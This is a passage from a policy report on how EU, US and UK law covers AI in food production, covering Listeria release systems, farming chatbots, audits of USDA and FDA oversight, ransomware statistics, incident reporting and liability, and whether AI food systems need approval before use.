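Adding food to the list would not bring in every important system. The Commission's examples exclude an AI that warns electricity operators of likely outages, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. This reasoning doesn't account for missed warnings, which matter once operators rely on the AI and have stopped looking for trouble themselves. A *Listeria* early-warning model would probably be excluded for the same reason, though it would be harder to exclude a system that released food by itself.

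The rules for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except those meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Whether a system updated monthly stays exempt will depend on how much retraining counts as a significant change.

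EU cybersecurity law treats food as critical. The NIS2 directive covers food wholesalers and industrial food producers, generally those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover. They have to manage risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers, and plan how to keep operating after an attack. Authorities usually investigate food companies only when they have evidence of a problem. NIS2 governs how a company runs its systems after the Machinery Regulation has governed a product's design before sale. A plant could comply with both laws even if a secure, properly installed AI approved contaminated ham for sale.

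Food law provides the most relevant check. In the EU, food companies must have procedures for controlling hazards and review them whenever a product or process changes. US rules cover validation in more detail. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most foods other than meat, requires companies to have evidence that their controls work and to validate them again after a change that could affect them. The same requirements apply when the control is an algorithm. But the FDA exempts cleaning controls from validation, and cleaning is often the main defence against *Listeria* after cooking.

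The example plant makes sliced meat, so in the US it would answer to the Department of Agriculture (USDA). The USDA requires meat plants to validate their hazard-control plans and may review new technology that could affect safety or its inspectors' work. Under its *Listeria* rule, a deli-meat plant that relies on cleaning alone and repeatedly finds contamination on a surface that touches food must hold the affected lots. Before selling them, it must either test enough samples to be statistically confident that they are clean or treat them to kill the bacteria. An AI couldn't replace that testing, even if it had an excellent record.

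These laws don't set a maximum miss rate for an AI. The USDA gives plants up to 90 days of production to finish validating the plan for a new product. In that time, the example plant would make about 25 contaminated lots. If the AI caught all 25, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11%, compared with 2% for hold-and-test. How strict the validation requirement is in practice depends on the inspector who decides whether the evidence is enough.

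In Britain, the Food Standards Agency (FSA) enforces law that makes food businesses responsible for safety whatever tools they use. Its advisers have not settled whether AI needs anything more. At a workshop held by the FSA Science Council, some participants wanted to judge AI like any other food-safety tool and thought current food law needed no major revision. For AI that inspects carcasses, participants proposed formal certification, trials of six months or more alongside human inspectors, and a new assessment after any material change to the model. These views are advice to the agency, not its policy.

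One participant expected the agency to ask, after a recall, how a company had trained its AI X-ray system. Asking before people eat the food would be more useful.

The US is also preparing guidance for infrastructure operators. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), an April concept note from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes advice on fail-safe controls, thorough testing and noticing when conditions move outside those in which the AI has been verified. The planned guidance will be voluntary and offer practices for operators "to consider". Its most useful aim for food companies may be to help them state their requirements to suppliers. No regulator has to approve the release system's supplier, so a contract may be the plant's best way to get the test data.

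### A chatbot for farmers

A farming chatbot doesn't count as high-risk under the AI Act. EU law requires its provider to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, and to mark generated text in a way other software can detect. Providers of chatbots already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking. Neither duty would have protected Wu's sesame, because he already knew the wrong advice came from a chatbot.

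The US and the UK don't require approval for farming chatbots. Human advisers often face stricter rules. EU countries, for example, run certificate schemes for people who advise professionally on pesticides, but a chatbot can give the same advice without passing any test. A regulator could fairly ask for evidence of a chatbot's accuracy on pesticide questions without assessing everything else it might say.

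American farmers may soon get public money to buy AI tools that no public body has tested. A 2026 farm bill passed by the House of Representatives would pay up to 90% of the cost of precision-farming and AI tools, according to a legal guide published by Mondaq. The bill relies on private-sector frameworks, not USDA rules, to decide which tools qualify.

### What regulators know about the AI in use

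A regulator has to know where AI is used in food production before it can check it. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (May 2026) reported on 82 AI uses operating within the department. USDA rules require a senior official to review each system's risks and authorise it before it operates, but no official had done this for 73 of the 82 uses. Two of the other nine lacked required records.

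The inspectors also picked eight uses that looked important enough to need an assessment of their possible effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The department had not carried out or documented the required reviews. It compiled its list of AI uses from yearly reports by the staff responsible for them, so the inspectors couldn't confirm that the list was complete. They concluded that the department had put adopting AI ahead of controlling it.

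The audit doesn't show that any of these systems was unsafe or had been hacked, and it didn't examine AI used by food companies. The USDA accepted all four recommendations and promised to carry them out by the end of 2026. Still, the result is a poor sign for oversight of the industry, because the department can order its own staff to declare the AI they use and yet couldn't produce a list that its auditors could verify. Finding every AI system in thousands of private plants would be much harder.

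The second warning came on 19 November 2026 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* examined 16 duties that Congress had given the USDA and the FDA, and found that the agencies had met five of them only partly or not at all. According to MeriTalk, neither agency continuously shared threat information with CISA, the infrastructure security agency, or ran a cyber exercise for the food sector. The FDA also lacked coordinated plans for responding to a cyber emergency.

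The USDA and the FDA both blamed a lack of money and staff. The USDA office responsible for this work had no full-time staff or dedicated funding for it. The FDA also had no dedicated funding, and it had no formal way to collect cybersecurity data from food companies. The FDA's parent department accepted GAO's three recommendations to it, but the USDA rejected its two and asked GAO to withdraw them or address them to someone else. GAO refused, according to American Greatness' *Hackers Could Poison America’s Food Supply, GAO Warns, As Ransomware Attacks Soar* (2026).

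The best count of attacks comes from an industry group, the Food and Agriculture Information Sharing and Analysis Center.

| Period | Recorded ransomware incidents in food and agriculture |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 167 |
| 2024 | 206 |
| 2025 | 295 |
| January to July 2026 | 227 |

Food and Ag-ISAC's *State of the Threat* (2026) reports that the 2026 figure is 62% higher than in the same months of 2025. It also reports that incidents rose by 29% in 2025, but the counts in the table show a rise of 43%, so the group may have revised its 2024 figure. Better detection could explain part of the growth. The counts cover attacks on food companies in general and don't show how many involved AI.

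Even a well-staffed regulator would struggle to check an AI by visiting plants. The FDA has to inspect high-risk food facilities at least once every three years. A supplier that updates its model every month would release 36 versions in that time, and the inspector might be reading test results for the first one. USDA inspectors visit meat plants far more often, but a visit doesn't show what the model misses. Paperwork can mislead inspectors too. Participants in the FSA workshop warned that AI could help badly run companies produce impressive safety plans that nobody follows, and that an AI checking records might accept falsified ones.

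Unlike a single plant, a regulator can combine results from many plants. Suppose an inspector tests ten random lots a year at each of the 100 plants that share the release system. If the AI at one plant stopped catching contamination, ten perfect tests would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any there. If it failed at all 100 plants for a year, the 1,000 tests would find about ten contaminated lots, compared with about one every ten years if the system were working. But the regulator could connect those ten results only if it knew which plants used the same software. A simple register of suppliers and versions would show this, and would do more good than its modest cost suggests.

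### Who has to report a failure

Most reporting duties depend on the harm or the hazard and not on whether AI caused it.

| What happened | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated ham reaches shops | The food company tells the food authority immediately | The meat plant tells the USDA within 24 hours | The food company tells the FSA and its local authority immediately |
| A serious cyberattack stops a large food plant | The company gives an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 | The FDA has no dedicated channel for food companies to report it | The 2018 network-security rules left food out |
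| A driverless tractor kills a farm worker | National workplace rules apply; reporting by makers of high-risk AI is due by August 2028 | The employer tells the workplace-safety agency within eight hours, but many small farms are exempt from enforcement | The employer tells the workplace-safety regulator |
| A chatbot's advice destroys a crop | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |

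Companies must report FDA-regulated foods that could cause serious illness or death to the agency's online registry, normally within 24 hours. A company doesn't have to report contamination that began in its own plant if it found and dealt with the problem before the food shipped. This spares the agency thousands of reports about food that nobody ate. But if a plant's AI approved 20 contaminated lots and a laboratory test then caught them all before they shipped, the FDA might never learn of the AI's errors.

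Those caught errors can reveal a bad update before it causes harm. Regulators could require companies to report them without requiring a report for every positive swab. For example, companies could report any week in which an AI release system missed more than its permitted number of lots, even if another safeguard stopped those lots. The supplier should receive the same report so that it can warn the other plants.

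NIS2 has a different gap. Its reporting duty covers events that compromise data or computer services, which clearly includes a ransomware attack but probably excludes a model that works normally and misjudges a new recipe.

### Who pays

The food company usually pays first for a recall, and American manufacturers face the strict liability that Marler described. They can try to recover the money from the AI supplier, but whether they succeed depends largely on the contract. Suppose a recall costs the plant $5 million and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, or $100,000. The supplier would pay at most 2% of the cost, even though it trained the model and wrote the update.

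Farmers have less protection. According to the Mondaq guide, US pesticide law holds the person who applies a chemical responsible for using it legally, whatever an AI recommended. A farmer who followed bad advice could lose the crop and also be penalized for the spraying. The guide also describes recent US cases in which courts let product-liability claims against software developers proceed, including one against the chatbot company Character Technologies that was settled in January 2026. Those cases concerned harm to people, so they are weak evidence that a farmer could recover the value of a lost sesame crop.

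A new EU product-liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It makes it easier for injured people to get evidence from a manufacturer and to prove complicated technical claims, but it doesn't cover damage to property used only for work. Someone injured by a driverless tractor could use it, while a commercial farmer who lost a crop would have to rely on a contract or national negligence law. Britain's 1987 product-liability law also excludes business property, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software sold on its own.

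Insurance could fill part of the gap. According to the Mondaq guide, commercial insurers are already pressing farmers to document the data they feed into AI tools. An insurer that covered crop losses from AI advice would have a strong reason to measure how often the advice was wrong, and could charge higher premiums for less accurate systems.

### Approval before use or existing law

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, justifies AI-specific rules by saying that existing legislation is "insufficient" because people often can't find out why an AI made a decision. For food, a better argument for approval is that liability fails in the cases that matter most. Someone with listeriosis may never trace it to a particular pack of ham, in which case the company responsible doesn't pay. If one faulty update caused recalls at 100 plants, at $5 million each, the total cost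 would be $500 million. A small supplier would go bankrupt long before it had paid that much, even if its contracts didn't limit its liability.

Approval could also save effort. Without it, 100 plants that use the same AI each have to judge whether it works, mostly from data that the supplier controls. A regulator could examine the full record once, and each plant would then only have to show that its products and equipment resemble those in the tests.

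Supporters of existing food law can reply that it already holds the right party responsible. The plant's operator knows its drains, recipes and cleaning staff, and must validate its controls whatever technology it uses. Approval might weaken that responsibility if managers treated a certificate as proof that the AI would work on their line. Some FSA workshop participants also warned that unnecessary standards could hold back innovation. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly allowed more time without fixing this. Strict approval could also delay a system that would make food safer.

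Updates make approval harder, because a regulator that took six months to approve each monthly update would always be behind. The FDA has dealt with a similar problem by letting makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for future changes. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without applying again. A food regulator could do the same if the plan set a test for every update and limited how many plants received it at once.

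Existing law seems adequate for an AI that grades apples or suggests where to swab, because mistakes do little harm or other checks remain. The case for requiring approval is much stronger when an AI replaces a laboratory test at many plants, as the release system would. A rule limited to such systems would cover far fewer products than a general licence for food AI, but somebody would still have to review the evidence. The USDA had no full-time staff even for its existing cybersecurity duties in the food sector. Without new reviewers, perhaps funded by supplier fees, approval would depend mainly on the supplier's own account of how well its system works.
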